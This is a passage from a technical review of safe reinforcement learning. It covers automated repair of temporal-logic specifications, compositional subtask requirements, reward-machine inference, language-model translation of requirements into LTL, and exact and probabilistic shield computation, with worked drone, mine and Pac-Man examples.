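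- Assumption 2: G ¬(highwater ∧ methane). The two never occur together.

While assumption 2 holds, the strategy is to pump after high water, stop after methane, and otherwise do either. A shield leaves the choice in those other cases to the agent, which can pump when electricity is cheap.

If high water and methane occur together, guarantee 1 requires the pump to be on at the next step and guarantee 2 requires it to be off, so the shield has no valid action. The full formula doesn't help to choose one, because an implication is true whenever its left side is false. Once the environment has broken an assumption, the run satisfies the specification even if the controller causes an explosion.

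### Repairing the formula while the agent runs

Georgescu and colleagues' method, RepairRL, changes the specification when this happens.

1. An engineer writes the specification and a labelling that translates the MDP's states and actions into its true-or-false variables. A synthesis tool called Spectra computes the first shield.
2. At every step, a checker compares the environment's behaviour with the assumptions. If it finds a violation, it pauses the agent and passes on the trace, the record of states and actions up to that point.
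3. A program for inductive logic programming, which searches for logical rules that fit given examples, proposes weaker assumptions that allow the trace.
4. Spectra checks whether the original guarantees are realizable under the weaker assumptions. If they are, it builds a new shield and the agent carries on.
5. If they are not, Spectra produces a counter-strategy, meaning a way for the environment to force a violation. The learning program uses it to weaken a guarantee, and the two programs repeat this until the result is realizable.

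In the mine example, step 3 drops assumption 2 and step 4 fails. Step 5 then changes guarantee 1 to G (highwater ∧ ¬methane → X pump), so the pump no longer has to run when there is methane.

The repair procedure comes from *Adapting specifications for reactive controllers* (Buckworth, Alrajeh and colleagues, 2023), which reports that it found a realizable specification in almost all benchmark cases. Georgescu and colleagues state a soundness theorem for the procedure, which says that any run that satisfied the old assumptions also satisfies the new ones, and that the same holds for the guarantees. If the repair stops at step 4, only the assumptions have been weakened, so the guarantees must hold in more situations than before. The new formula is then stricter than the old one and counts as a refinement, as AutoSpec's output does. The user gives up part of the original guarantees only if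 the repair reaches step 5, which weakens them.

Which guarantee to weaken is partly a matter of taste. Keeping guarantee 1 and weakening guarantee 2 to G (methane ∧ ¬highwater → X ¬pump) would be equally sound logically, but the controller would then pump despite methane when the water is high. Georgescu and colleagues choose the other repair because they assume that pumping after methane is highly dangerous. That is surely right for a mine, but the formulas don't encode whether a flood or an explosion is worse, so someone has to supply that ranking or inspect the result.

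The researchers also add a liveness goal that high water must always clear eventually. Once high water and methane can occur together, permanent methane would make this goal impossible, so they add the assumption that a two-step methane-free window keeps recurring. The realizability check is useful here because it exposes an assumption that an engineer might have left unstated. The checker can't detect a violation of this assumption, because a methane-free window might always come later, so it can only warn that none has occurred for a long time.

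### What the repaired shields achieved

In the pump experiment, Georgescu and colleagues trained agents for 200,000 steps in a mine where assumption 2 held, then tested them in one where it didn't. The reward is negative because it adds up penalties for pumping, switching and high water. DQN is a standard deep-learning agent, and its results are averages over ten seeds.

| Controller | Reward in the test | Success in the test |
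|---|---|---|
| Fixed strategy from the original formula | −821 | 0% |
| Fixed strategy from the repaired formula | −1018 | 100% |
| DQN without a shield | −672 | 0% |
| DQN with a static shield that lets any action through when none is valid | −747 | 0% |
| DQN with the adaptive shield | −765 | 100% |

"Success" means satisfying the repaired guarantees, which is an understandable choice because no controller could have satisfied the original ones. But it makes the adaptive shield's 100% success rate close to automatic, because the shield enforces the same formula that is used to measure success. The reward is more informative. The adaptive agent's costs were about a quarter lower than those of the fixed strategy that met the same guarantees.

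The second test uses the Atari game Seaquest, in which a submarine rescues divers and has to surface for oxygen. The original specification assumes that the submarine uses one unit of oxygen per step under water, but in the test, consumption doubles once the level falls to 48 out of 64. Agents with a static shield built from the original formula ran out of oxygen in every run and scored zero. Those with the adaptive shield never ran out and scored 58.8 on average. Agents with a shield built in advance from the repaired formula also never ran out and scored 75.6, but with five seeds and standard errors of 20.4 and 13.9 points, the difference in score could be due to chance. Repairing the formula during the run therefore probably reduces performance little compared with using the correct one from the start.

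The original goals included rescuing divers at four depths, and the published log shows that the repair deleted the goals for the two deepest, 68 and 92. The submarine moves four units of depth per step, so a return trip takes 34 steps to depth 68 and 46 steps to depth 92. At the double rate, a full tank lasts 32 steps, too few for either trip. But if each dive begins at the normal rate, the tank lasts 16 + 24 = 40 steps, enough for depth 68. The published specification contains one rule under which the double rate never ends and another under which it is off at the surface, so it isn't clear that the repair had to delete the goal at 68. The reported success rate counts only oxygen, so it wouldn't reflect the deleted goals.

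Repair can also come too late. The original shield would let a submarine sit at depth 92 with 30 units of oxygen, because it needs only 23 steps to surface. If consumption doubled then, the oxygen would last 15 steps, and no new shield could save the submarine. This doesn't happen in the experiment, where consumption doubles after 16 steps of a dive, when the submarine is at most 16 steps from the surface and has oxygen for 24. Georgescu and colleagues state as a corollary that the repaired winning region always contains the agent's current state. Their proof doesn't seem to establish this, since a specification can be realizable from the start of the game but not from the state of a submarine that is already too deep.

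Pausing the agent during the repair is easy in a game, but in a mine the water would keep rising while the agent waited. Georgescu and colleagues acknowledge that the exchange between the two programs could become a bottleneck for large specifications, but they don't report how long repairs take.

### Revising only the subtask requirements

Some systems can adjust to failure without changing the user's formula. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning Systems via Compositionality* (Neary, Samyal et al., 2023) starts from a requirement on the whole task, such as reaching the goal with probability at least 0.95. A designer divides the task into subtasks, each with entry states, exit states, a time limit and its own agent. An optimiser then assigns each subtask c a required success rate p_c, minimising the sum of these rates while still allowing some plan to meet the overall requirement.

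Each training round spends 50,000 steps on one subtask. The algorithm then estimates the subtask's success rate from 300 runs and solves the optimisation again with extra constraints. It never sets p_c below a rate the agent has already achieved. Once an agent has used its budget of 500,000 steps, the algorithm doesn't set p_c above the achieved rate either.

The main experiment uses a labyrinth with twelve subtasks, lava in some rooms and a 10% chance that any action slips. The optimiser first chose the shortest route, four subtasks that lead straight down past the lava. It required a success rate of 0.97 in the top lava room, but the agent there reached only 0.88 after its full training budget, so no route through that room could reach an overall success rate of 0.95. The optimiser then switched to a detour of five subtasks and required 0.99 for each, which gives an overall rate of about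 0.951 (0.99⁵). The agents met these requirements after roughly 1.5 million training steps in total, or 25 minutes on a laptop. A single agent for the whole labyrinth needed about 30 million steps, though Neary and colleagues point out that it did not have the division into subtasks.

They prove that the whole system meets its requirement if every agent achieves its p_c from every one of its entry states. This avoids a weakness in AutoSpec's success rates, which depend on where in a region the previous policy leaves the agent. However, the 300 runs in the experiments started from random entry states, so they measured an average rather than the worst case. The plan also exceeds the target by only 0.1 percentage points, while a rate of 0.99 measured over 300 runs has a standard error of about 0.6 points. Still, direct measurements of the whole system closely matched the predictions.

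The result of 0.88 could have meant that the room was too dangerous or that the agent needed more practice. Neary and colleagues attribute it to the slipping. A wrong diagnosis would have done little harm here, because the user still gets 0.95 by another route. In a method like RepairRL, however, a wrong diagnosis can make the user lose a goal. If no combination of subtasks reaches 0.95, the algorithm reports that the problem is infeasible, and a person then decides whether to accept more failures, allow more training or divide the task differently.

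### Learning the task from examples

Another option is to infer the specification from runs of the task, usually as a reward machine, an automaton whose transitions carry rewards. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) uses the standard example of a robot that delivers coffee in a simulated office. The machine starts in state u₀ and moves to u₁ when the robot picks up coffee. When the robot then reaches the office, the machine moves to an accepting state and gives a reward of 1. As with an LTL automaton, the agent observes the machine's state along with its own position.

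To learn the machine, a program searches for an automaton, usually a small one, that gives every recorded run the reward it earned. Suppose the run "coffee, office" earned 1, "office" earned 0 and "office, coffee, office" earned 1. A machine that rewards every visit to the office gets the second run wrong, while the machine above fits all three. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning Systems via Compositionality* traces the idea to work from 2019 and 2020 on learning the machine and the policy together.

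Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026), in *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, work with much less information. Their method uses the states an agent passed through and its policy, but not the rewards, the labels ("coffee", "office") or the reward machine's states. They show what trajectory data is enough to recover the machine. A second version needs less data because the learner can query extensions of particular trajectories. The demonstrations use small grid worlds.

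The available runs limit what a learner can infer. If a fragile plant stands in a corner that no recorded run crossed, a machine that forbids hitting it and a machine that ignores it fit the data equally well. A learner that can request new runs could find out which machine is correct. *Inferring Reward Machines and Transition Machines from Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2025) contrasts this with passive learning from a fixed set of runs, which is harder but more useful in practice where interaction is limited. A passive learner that prefers smaller machines would choose the one that ignores the plant, with no evidence that hitting it is acceptable.

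### Formulas drafted by language models

A user who can't write temporal logic can describe the task in English and let a language model draft the formula. Language models are now the most common approach to automatic translation, according to *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (2026). Translating by hand is error-prone. *Little Tricky Logic*, a 2022 study of LTL misconceptions, found that researchers and learners made most of their errors when translating English to LTL.

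In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) gave six general-purpose models 15 requirements from real software documents, five times each, and checked the resulting 450 formulas by hand. On a single attempt, the best model (GPT 5.2) was right 83% of the time and the worst (GPT 5-mini) 63%. Overall, about a quarter of the formulas were wrong.

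The hardest requirement, for which 17% of answers were correct, allowed a manual override (p) except under two conditions, e and h. A typical wrong answer was G ((a ∧ ¬e ∧ ¬h) → X p), where a means that an automatic mode is active. This formula makes the override available when neither condition holds but has no effect when one does, so a shield built from it would never block a forbidden override. Newcomb and Ochoa counted 23 errors in which a formula could be true of a run that broke the requirement. These errors are the most worrying for safety because the shield would not detect the violation.

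Connecting a formula to the environment, a step called grounding, adds further errors. For example, a shield needs a definition of which states count as "at the loading dock". English and Walker (2025), in *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation*, found that existing systems translate the logical structure reliably but struggle with grounding. *GinSign* (2025) reports that two earlier systems got the structure right 95–100% of the time. When the test also required correct grounding, the one system that attempted it fell to 73.6% in a traffic-light domain, 59.0% in search and rescue and 38.8% in a warehouse.

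Newcomb and Ochoa tested models from 2025, and newer ones may do better. But better models may not be enough, because people leave things out of their requirements. In *Feedback Makes Perfect*, Ye and Yin (2026) tested seven models on 500 requirements in signal temporal logic, a relative of LTL with real-valued signals and time limits. The best models reached about 89% on the first attempt, and the newest was no better than its predecessor.

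Ye and Yin then added a loop in which the system translates each formula back into English and the user either accepts it or explains what is wrong. For example, the requirement that a blind "must remain closed for the next 5 minutes" first produced a formula that was true if the blind was closed at even one moment in that time. The English version made the mistake obvious, and one correction fixed it. With up to ten rounds, the four strongest models reached 98.0–99.2%. Telling a model that it was wrong without saying why removed most of the gain.

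In the main experiment, another language model played the user and decided when to accept. Its judgments seem sound: experts agreed with 398 of 400 in a calibration test and confirmed 629 of 634 accepted formulas. In 280 sessions with real people, the four strongest models produced a formula that the user accepted at least 92.5% of the time. Ye and Yin don't report how often these people were right to accept.

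### Checking a changed formula against the user's intent

People probably don't reliably notice when a formula is wrong. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, showed 62 people specifications for a simple game of capture the flag. For each one, participants had to decide whether every plan that satisfied it would win (making it "valid"), whether some such plan could lose, or whether no plan could satisfy it. They were right 45% of the time. Always answering "valid" would have scored 50% on average, because half of the specifications in the pool were valid. Participants did especially badly on specifications that allowed a loss, and they were almost as confident when wrong as when right. People who knew formal methods did somewhat better but tended to be overconfident.

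Putting the formulas in plain English didn't significantly improve accuracy, which seems to conflict with Ye and Yin's results, but the tasks differ. Ye and Yin's users compared a sentence with something they already had in mind, whereas Siu and colleagues asked people to foresee everything an agent might do under a rule. Checking a changed formula involves the second, harder task. For example, "Reach the part of the room left of the six-metre line" is easy to read, but the user may not realise that the charger is on the right.

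Tightening can therefore also lose the user's intent. Apart from the flaw in OrRefine, any run that satisfies AutoSpec's refined formula also satisfies the original, but the refinement can exclude runs that the user would have preferred, and it preserves any mistake in the original. Repair can remove a mistaken assumption, but it can also drop a goal that the user cared about more than the ones it kept. In principle, the choice between tightening and repair should depend on whether the original formula is realizable. Where a reliable finite model exists, a synthesis tool can check this first, and if the formula is realizable, there is no reason to weaken a guarantee. Without such a model, one can't tell from a low success rate alone whether the task is impossible or the agent is poorly trained.

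Experiments with users could test whether either kind of change keeps the user's intent. Before any software changes the formula, users could watch recorded runs, including some in which an assumption fails, and mark each one as acceptable or not. Researchers would keep these marks hidden from the software and count how often the new formula agrees with them. The score would fall when a tightened formula rejects acceptable runs or a repaired one accepts bad runs. Neither Ambadkar and colleagues nor Georgescu and colleagues ran a test like this; both scored their agents against formulas. Ye and Yin's sessions come closest, but they concern new formulas rather than changes to existing ones. With RepairRL's readable log of each repair, users could at least object to a deleted goal, although the results from capture the flag suggest that many would approve a bad repair.

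## Computing an exact shield from a model

Given a safety rule and a model of the environment, a program can compute the shield before training begins, so the agent doesn't have to learn what is unsafe by breaking the rule.

The strongest argument for computing an exact shield is that its proof covers every sequence of actions the shield allows. The proof holds for an untrained agent that acts at random, for the same agent after a million steps, and for a different agent with a different reward. A proof about a neural network applies only to that network and stops applying once further training changes the weights. Computing the shield doesn't use the reward, so a designer can change the task and keep the shield.

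Bloem and colleagues introduced shields in 2015 for reactive systems, which are programs, such as controllers, that respond continually to their inputs. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues applied them to reinforcement learning in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017; AAAI 2018). They argue that simple means can be enough to keep a learning algorithm safe, even when the algorithm itself is very complex.

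### A game against the environment

A strict shield guards against every outcome with a probability above zero, however unlikely. This turns the MDP into a two-player game between the agent and an imaginary opponent. In each round, the agent picks an action a in the current state s, and the opponent picks the next state from Post(s, a), the set of all s′ with P(s′ | s, a) > 0. The opponent wins if the game ever reaches a bad state; otherwise the agent wins.

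A state is dangerous if the opponent can force a visit to a bad state from there. The winning region consists of all the other states. To find the dangerous states, the algorithm works backwards from the set B of bad states:

D₀ = B

Dₖ₊₁ = Dₖ ∪ {s : for every action a, Post(s, a) contains a state in Dₖ}

Dₖ holds the states from which the opponent can force a bad state within k steps. The algorithm stops when a round adds no new states, which must happen eventually because the number of states is finite. D denotes the final set.

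The resulting shield works because every state outside D has at least one action with no outcome in D. Otherwise, another round would have added that state to D. The shield allows exactly the actions with no outcome in D, so an agent that starts outside D always has an allowed action and always stays outside D. The shield is also no stricter than necessary, because every action it blocks has an outcome in D, where the opponent can force a bad state whatever the agent does next.

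The same method works for rules about the order of events if each state also includes the state of the formula's automaton. A state is then bad if the automaton has read a bad prefix.

### Running the algorithm by hand

In a variation on the example in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a drone flies over a small map with columns 1 to 4 from west to east and rows A to D from south to north. A building covers 4A, 4B and 4C. Row D is a landing strip, where the drone lands safely. The drone can fly north or east, but a southwest wind may push it off course. Flying north therefore moves it one cell north or northeast, and flying east moves it one cell east or northeast.

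- Start: D₀ contains the building, 4A, 4B and 4C.
- Round 1: From 3A, north can end in 4B, and east always hits the building. From 3B, north can end in 4C, and east again always hits the building. Both cells are dangerous. 3C is not, because north leads to 3D or 4D, which are both on the landing strip.
- Round 2: From 2A, both north and east can end in 3B, which is now dangerous, so 2A is dangerous too. 2B is not, because north leads to 2C or 3C.
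- Round 3: From 1A, north leads to 1B or 2B, and neither is dangerous. Nothing changes, so the algorithm stops.

The winning region is 1A, 1B, 1C, 2B, 2C, 3C and the landing strip. Inside it, the shield blocks only three moves: east from 1A, 2B and 3C. It blocks the move from 1A because that move can take the drone to 2A, even though the drone would hit the building from there only if the wind blew it off course on two moves north in a row.

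A simple program would recheck every cell in every round, and a large map could need almost as many rounds as it has cells. A faster program keeps a count, for each state, of the actions not yet ruled out. When a state joins D, the program looks up the transitions that lead into it, rules out the actions they belong to, and lowers the counts. Any state whose count reaches zero also joins D. For example, 2A starts with a count of two, and both of its actions can lead to 3B, so its count drops to zero when 3B joins. Each state joins D at most once, so the program handles each transition at most once, and the running time is linear in the size of the graph. However, the graph grows very fast as the designer adds features.

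### Allowing a small risk

A strict shield treats a one-in-a-million gust as if it were certain, so it may block almost every action. A probabilistic shield takes the probabilities into account. It normally looks only h steps ahead, because an event with even a tiny fixed chance at every step will eventually happen. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* suggests setting h to the length of the mission, the expected battery life or the time that a safety procedure needs.

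Let x(s, h) be the lowest probability of reaching a bad state within h steps from s that any policy can achieve. It follows a recursion:

x(s, h) = 1 if s is bad

x(s, 0) = 0 if s is not bad

x(s, h) = min over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · x(s′, h − 1) otherwise, where the sum runs over s′

The program computes the values for h = 1, uses them to compute the values for h = 2, and so on. Each step takes one pass through the transitions. The sum inside the minimum is the risk of action a, assuming the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards. The shield allows the action if this risk is at most a threshold ε.

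Suppose the wind pushes the drone off course on 10% of its moves, and h is 5, long enough for any flight on the map to end. The table shows the cells where at least one action has a nonzero risk.

| Cell | Strict shield | Risk of north | Risk of east |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | Allows north only | 0 | 0.009 |
| 2A | Dangerous | 0.01 | 0.181 |
| 2B | Allows north only | 0 | 0.09 |
| 3A | Dangerous | 0.19 | 1 |
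| 3B | Dangerous | 0.1 | 1 |
| 3C | Allows north only | 0 | 0.9 |

From 3B, the drone hits the building if the wind blows on its way north, which has probability 0.1. From 3A, it needs two calm moves in a row to avoid the building, so the risk is 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. From 2A, it hits the building only if the wind blows twice, which has probability 0.01. With ε = 0.05, the shield lets the drone fly east from 1A and north from 2A but blocks east from 2B. No action is acceptable in 3A or 3B, so a designer needs a fallback there, such as the least risky action.

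A simulation in the same article shows how the threshold ε changes an agent's behaviour. A drone had to deliver a package past some buildings, with a 5% chance in each cell that the wind would displace it. Without a shield, it learned to take the shortest and narrowest path. With ε at 0.03 or 0.05 and a horizon of 20 steps, it still flew between the buildings but kept slightly further from the walls. With ε at 0, it flew around the buildings and received a lower final reward.

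*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) uses a relative threshold instead. Its δ-shield allows an action if δ times its risk is no greater than the risk of the safest action available. With δ = 0.5, the agent may take actions up to twice as risky as the safest one. This rule always leaves the agent at least one action. But wherever a risk-free action exists, it is as strict as the absolute shield, so it would block east from 1A because of its 0.009 risk. And where the safest action has a risk of 40%, a δ of 0.5 allows an action with a risk of 80%.

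### How allowed risks add up

Neither threshold limits an agent's total risk. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* illustrates this with an agent that chooses, at each of four steps, between action A, which is harmless, and action B, which leads to a bad state with probability 0.1. The agent's probability of reaching a bad state within the four steps must be at most 0.1.

At the first step, the shield allows B because an agent that takes B once and then A three times has a risk of exactly 0.1. If the agent survives, the shield repeats the check at the next step and gets the same result. An agent can therefore take B all four times, which leads to a bad state with probability 1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.34, more than three times the limit. Over twenty steps, the probability would be about 0.88. The risk can exceed the limit because the shield ensures only that an acceptable continuation exists, not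 that the agent follows it.

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* presents this as a deliberate choice. The alternative, blocking B once the agent has used it, would penalize the agent for a past risk that caused no harm. Such policies also tend to be conservative and hard to compute. This argument has some merit, since a drone that has survived a gust is no more likely to crash because of it. But the shield limits risk per move rather than per flight, so it doesn't support an operator's promise that at most one flight in ten will end in a crash. Jansen and colleagues warn that their δ-shield has the same weakness. They considered judging each action on the assumption that the agent makes the worst possible choices afterwards, which would give a real bound, but found that this could leave the agent with no allowed actions.

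Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*. In one benchmark, a power-management problem with 797 states, an agent trained without regard for safety reached a bad state with probability 0.479. They shielded the agent with a variant of the δ-shield that allows an action if it adds no more than a fixed amount of risk. At limits of 0.2, 0.05 and 0.01, the shield allowed every action, so the probability stayed at 0.479. In other benchmarks the same kind of shield blocked as much as a strict one, and Heck and colleagues describe δ as hard to tune.

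They also prove that any shield that solves the problem involves a trade-off. Suppose a coin toss sends an agent to room 1 or room 2. Each room has a harmless exit and an exit to a bad state, and the probability of reaching the bad state must not exceed 0.5. An agent that would take the bad exit in only one room, whichever it is, stays within this limit, but an agent that would take it in both rooms has a risk of 1.

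An agent arrives in room 1 and picks the bad exit. Whether the agent is safe depends on what it would have done in room 2, which the shield cannot determine. If the shield blocks the exit, it interferes with an agent that was within the limit. If it allows the exit, it has to block the bad exit in room 2, which interferes with a different agent that was within the limit. For any limit strictly between 0 and 1, Heck and colleagues construct a five-state environment of this kind, in which no shield can both keep every agent within the limit and leave every safe agent alone. A strict shield does both only when the limit is zero.

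### A risk budget in the state

Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, bound the total risk by making the agent plan its risks in advance. They add a number q to every state, which is how much probability of reaching a bad state the agent is still allowed. The value of q starts at the overall limit p.

Let β(s) be the lowest probability of ever reaching a bad state from s, with no limit on the number of steps. In state (s, q), the agent outputs a probability x_a for each action a and a budget α(s′) for each state s′ where it might land. The shield accepts only outputs that meet two conditions:

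α(s′) ≥ β(s′) for every s′

Σ x_a · P(s′ | s, a) · α(s′) ≤ q, where the sum runs over all a and s′

If the agent then lands in s′, its new state is (s′, α(s′)). The first condition makes the agent give a state at least as much budget as the safest policy would need there. In a bad state β is 1, so a bad outcome always needs a budget of 1. The second condition stops the expected budget from rising.

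With p = 0.1, an agent that takes B has a 0.1 chance of landing in a bad state and a 0.9 chance of surviving with some budget q′. The second condition becomes 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × q′ ≤ 0.1, so q′ must be 0, and the agent can only take A from then on. Its total risk is 10%, as the designer intended. With p = 0.2, the agent has a budget of 0.111 after surviving the first B and 0.012 after surviving the second. It can't then take B a third time with certainty, but it can choose B at random with a probability of about 12%.

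The budget also works for the two rooms. Before the coin toss, the agent divides its budget of 0.5 between them. It can give room 1 a budget of 1 and room 2 a budget of 0, or the reverse, but it can't give both a budget of 1. The shield therefore never blocks an agent that stays within the limit. This doesn't contradict the impossibility proof, because this shield receives information about both rooms, while the shields that Heck and colleagues study receive only what has happened so far and the agent's current choice. However, the agent has to produce the extra outputs, so a designer can't simply attach this shield to an agent trained without it.

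Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that any memoryless policy for the enlarged MDP, meaning one that depends only on the current s and q, reaches a bad state with probability at most p. They show by induction on n that from (s, q), where s is not bad, the probability of reaching a bad state within n steps is at most q. For n = 0 the probability is zero. Suppose the claim holds for n. After one step the agent is either in a bad state, which has a budget of 1, or in another state, from which the probability of reaching a bad state within n more steps is at most the budget there. The probability for n + 1 steps is therefore at most the expected budget after the first step, which the second condition keeps at or below q. Since the bound holds for every n, it holds for runs of any length.

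The argument doesn't require the agent to follow the same policy at every step, so the bound still holds if the learning algorithm updates the policy during an episode. The theorem as stated doesn't cover that case.

Another theorem shows that if the program computes β exactly, the best policy in the enlarged MDP also earns the highest reward of any policy within the limit, including policies that use the whole history. In practice the program only approximates β. The usual method, value iteration, starts from zero and works upwards, so stopping early gives an estimate that is too low, and an agent could then plan for a budget too small to keep to. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues instead use interval iteration, which also approaches β from above, and take the upper estimate. This leaves a little of the budget unused, but the achievable reward approaches the optimum as the estimate tightens.

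These results assume that the MDP is finite, that the designer knows the transition probabilities that affect safety, and that some policy can meet the limit. For the reward to approach the optimum, some policy must have a risk strictly below the limit (Slater's condition).

The guarantee also applies to each episode separately, so training for 1,000 episodes with p = 0.05 could still cause 50 accidents on average. That may be acceptable for a game, but for a physical drone the designer would have to choose p based on the number of training flights.

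### Results with the risk budget

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues trained agents with PPO in six small environments.

| Environment | States | Risk limit | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | 462 | 0.001 | 25,000 |
| Colour bomb, version 1 | 81 | 0.05 | 25,000 |
| Colour bomb, version 2 | 900 | 0.05 | 100,000 |
| Bridge crossing, version 1 | 400 | 0.01 | 200,000 |
| Bridge crossing, version 2 | 400 | 0.01 | 200,000 |
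| Pac-Man with one ghost | over 100,000 | 0.01 | 500,000 |

In the colour-bomb grids, the agent must reach a coloured zone without touching a bomb, and one move in ten goes in a random wrong direction. In the bridge task, it must get past lava, and 4% of its moves go wrong. In media streaming, it must keep a data buffer from running empty while using the fast setting at most 20 times in 40 steps.

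The shielded agent stayed within the limit throughout training in every environment. In the colour-bomb and bridge grids, it also earned a reward at or near the maximum of 1. For media streaming, the main evidence for safety is the proof. A training run of 25,000 steps contains only 625 episodes, so an agent with a risk of 0.001 would break the rule less than once per run on average, and it would be hard to tell a risk of 0.001 from one of 0.002 on a learning curve.

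Two methods that limit risk through training, CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, appeared to learn the constraint but earned much less reward. When the researchers relaxed the limit to 0.5, CPO roughly reached the optimal policy in media streaming and the simpler colour-bomb grid, though much more slowly than the shielded agent. PPO-Lagrangian failed to converge in either environment. The shield had an advantage because its designers gave it the exact probabilities that matter for safety, while the other two methods had to learn from experience, so the comparison shows how much that knowledge helps when it is available.

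### Shields for agents without a budget

Heck and colleagues look for the best possible shield for an agent that outputs only its next choice. They describe two simple designs that keep a running total of the agent's risk. An optimistic shield calculates this total as if the agent would have acted as safely as possible on every branch that didn't happen. It never interferes with a safe agent, but in the two-room example it allows both bad exits. A pessimistic shield calculates the total as if the agent would have acted as unsafely as possible on those branches. It keeps every agent within the limit, but it allows neither bad exit, and in the experiments it was overly conservative, like a strict shield.

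A better design allows one of the two bad exits and blocks the other. Heck and colleagues call a shield saturated if it keeps every agent within the limit and can't allow any further policy without losing that property. They prove that such a shield always exists and give a way to approach one from experience. Their online shield begins by allowing only the safest actions. After each episode, it tries adding the choices the agent attempted, and keeps an addition only if the riskiest policy it would then allow is still within the limit. The result depends on the order of events, so if the agent visits room 1 first, the shield allows the bad exit there.

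The shield can change only after the episode ends. If it added choices immediately, it would allow the bad exit in an episode that led to room 1 and also in one that led to room 2, because both start from the same shield. The agent's risk would then be 1.

On a drone-delivery model with 87,000 states, an agent trained only for reward reached a bad state with probability 0.912. With the online shield and a limit of 0.2, that probability fell to 0.197. The online shield allowed 73% of the agent's choices at this limit, compared with 16% for a strict shield. With a limit of 0.05, the online shield allowed 25%. It processed more than 900 queries per second.

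The online shield's main weakness is that it needs a lot of experience. On a smaller drone model, with an agent that moved at random, it was no more permissive than the strict shield. This is probably because such an agent rarely repeats a history, so the choices the shield has learned to allow rarely come up again.

### Leaving out what doesn't affect safety

All of these computations go through every state of the model, but the model can leave out parts of the environment that don't affect safety. In Pac-Man, each dot is either there or eaten, so n dots multiply the number of states by 2ⁿ. If the ghosts' movements don't depend on the dots, the dots can't affect whether a ghost catches Pac-Man. A designer can therefore compute the shield from the positions of Pac-Man and the ghosts alone, while the agent still learns from the full game.

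Leaving features out of the model does not change the shield as long as those features have no influence on danger. If the ghosts moved faster once only a few dots were left, the model would have to include the number of dots. For a delivery drone, *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* suggests leaving out the target's location and the temperature.

This kind of reduction lies behind the same article's often-quoted statement that current shields can handle environments with billions of states. The article cites Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields*, the published version of the 2018 work. In the 2018 version, one Pac-Man maze has about 10⁵⁰ states with the dots and about 10¹² without them. So the reduced model actually has a trillion states, but no program ever solved it in one piece. Jansen and colleagues split up the computation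 in several ways:

- They looked only ten steps ahead.
- They computed the risks separately for each position, using only the states that the agent could reach from there within ten steps.
- They ignored ghosts too far away to reach Pac-Man in that time.
- They calculated the risk from each ghost separately and then combined the results as if the risks were independent.

The individual models had roughly a million states. For the largest maze, with four ghosts, the program solved 269,426 of these smaller problems in about five and a half hours on a single processor core, an average of 0.07 seconds each. Most of them were therefore presumably much smaller than a million states.

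Treating the ghosts separately makes the result inexact. Suppose Pac-Man is in a long corridor with a ghost approaching from each end. He could escape either ghost alone by running away from it, so the risk from each is close to zero. The combined risk is then also close to zero even though Pac-Man is trapped, because each risk is calculated using a different escape route and he can take only one.

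Over 300 training episodes, the shield raised the share of games won from 4% to 84% with one ghost and from 4% to 40% with two. With three ghosts it rose only from 1% to 7%, and with four the agent won no games with or without the shield. Jansen and colleagues attribute the poor results with three and four ghosts to the shield's horizon, since ten steps are too few to keep Pac-Man from getting surrounded. Treating the ghosts separately probably contributed too, because the shield then can't account for several closing in together.

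The figure of billions is therefore the size of the environment that a collection of approximate, short-range calculations covered. Without splitting up their models in this way, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues used models with up to about 100,000 states, and Heck and colleagues used models with up to about 87,000. These sizes are not upper limits, since Heck and colleagues computed the minimal risks for each of their models in less than a second.

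## Why exact shields stop scaling

The algorithm for a strict shield handles each transition of the model at most once, so its running time is proportional to the size of the model's graph. Designers usually describe the environment with a few variables rather than writing out the graph, and a program expands that description into a graph with one vertex for every combination of values. The graph therefore grows exponentially with the number of variables. Hidden information, other agents, continuous motion and rules about the order of events each make it larger.

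### State variables

If every variable takes ten values, four variables give 10⁴ states and ten variables give 10¹⁰. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling, 2024) describes shield computation as exponential in the number of state variables. Solving a safety game is EXPTIME-complete when the input is a list of variables and rules instead of a finished graph, so any correct algorithm takes exponential time on some inputs.

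With ten variables, memory is a tighter limit than time. Suppose there are five actions with four possible outcomes each. For each state, the finished shield stores one bit per action to record whether the action is allowed, so it takes 6.25 gigabytes for 10¹⁰ states. The transition graph used to compute it takes about a terabyte, because each state has 20 outgoing transitions and each transition needs about five bytes to identify the state it leads to. A program that handled 100 million transitions per second would process them all in about half an hour. For the robot arm with 25 coordinates, the same program would take about 60 billion years.

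A program can avoid storing the whole list of states by working out transitions from the rules as needed, or by storing a set of states as a compressed formula. The formula works well when the safe region has a simple shape, such as "at least two cells from any wall", but in the worst case it is as large as the list. Leaving out variables that don't affect safety is more dependable, because removing a variable with ten values divides the number of states by ten. The often-quoted figure of "billions of states" depends on this step.

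### The automaton for the formula

For a rule about the order of events, the algorithm works on pairs of an environment state and an automaton state, so the number of pairs is the product of the two state counts. The number of automaton states depends on the wording of the rule. Suppose that whenever a holds, b must hold within 20 steps. The automaton only has to track how long the oldest unanswered a has been waiting, which takes about 20 states. If b must instead hold exactly 20 steps later, the automaton has to record whether a held at each of the last 20 steps, which takes 2²⁰ states, or about a million. With a map of 10⁴ cells, that makes about 10¹⁰ pairs, as many as the ten variables above.

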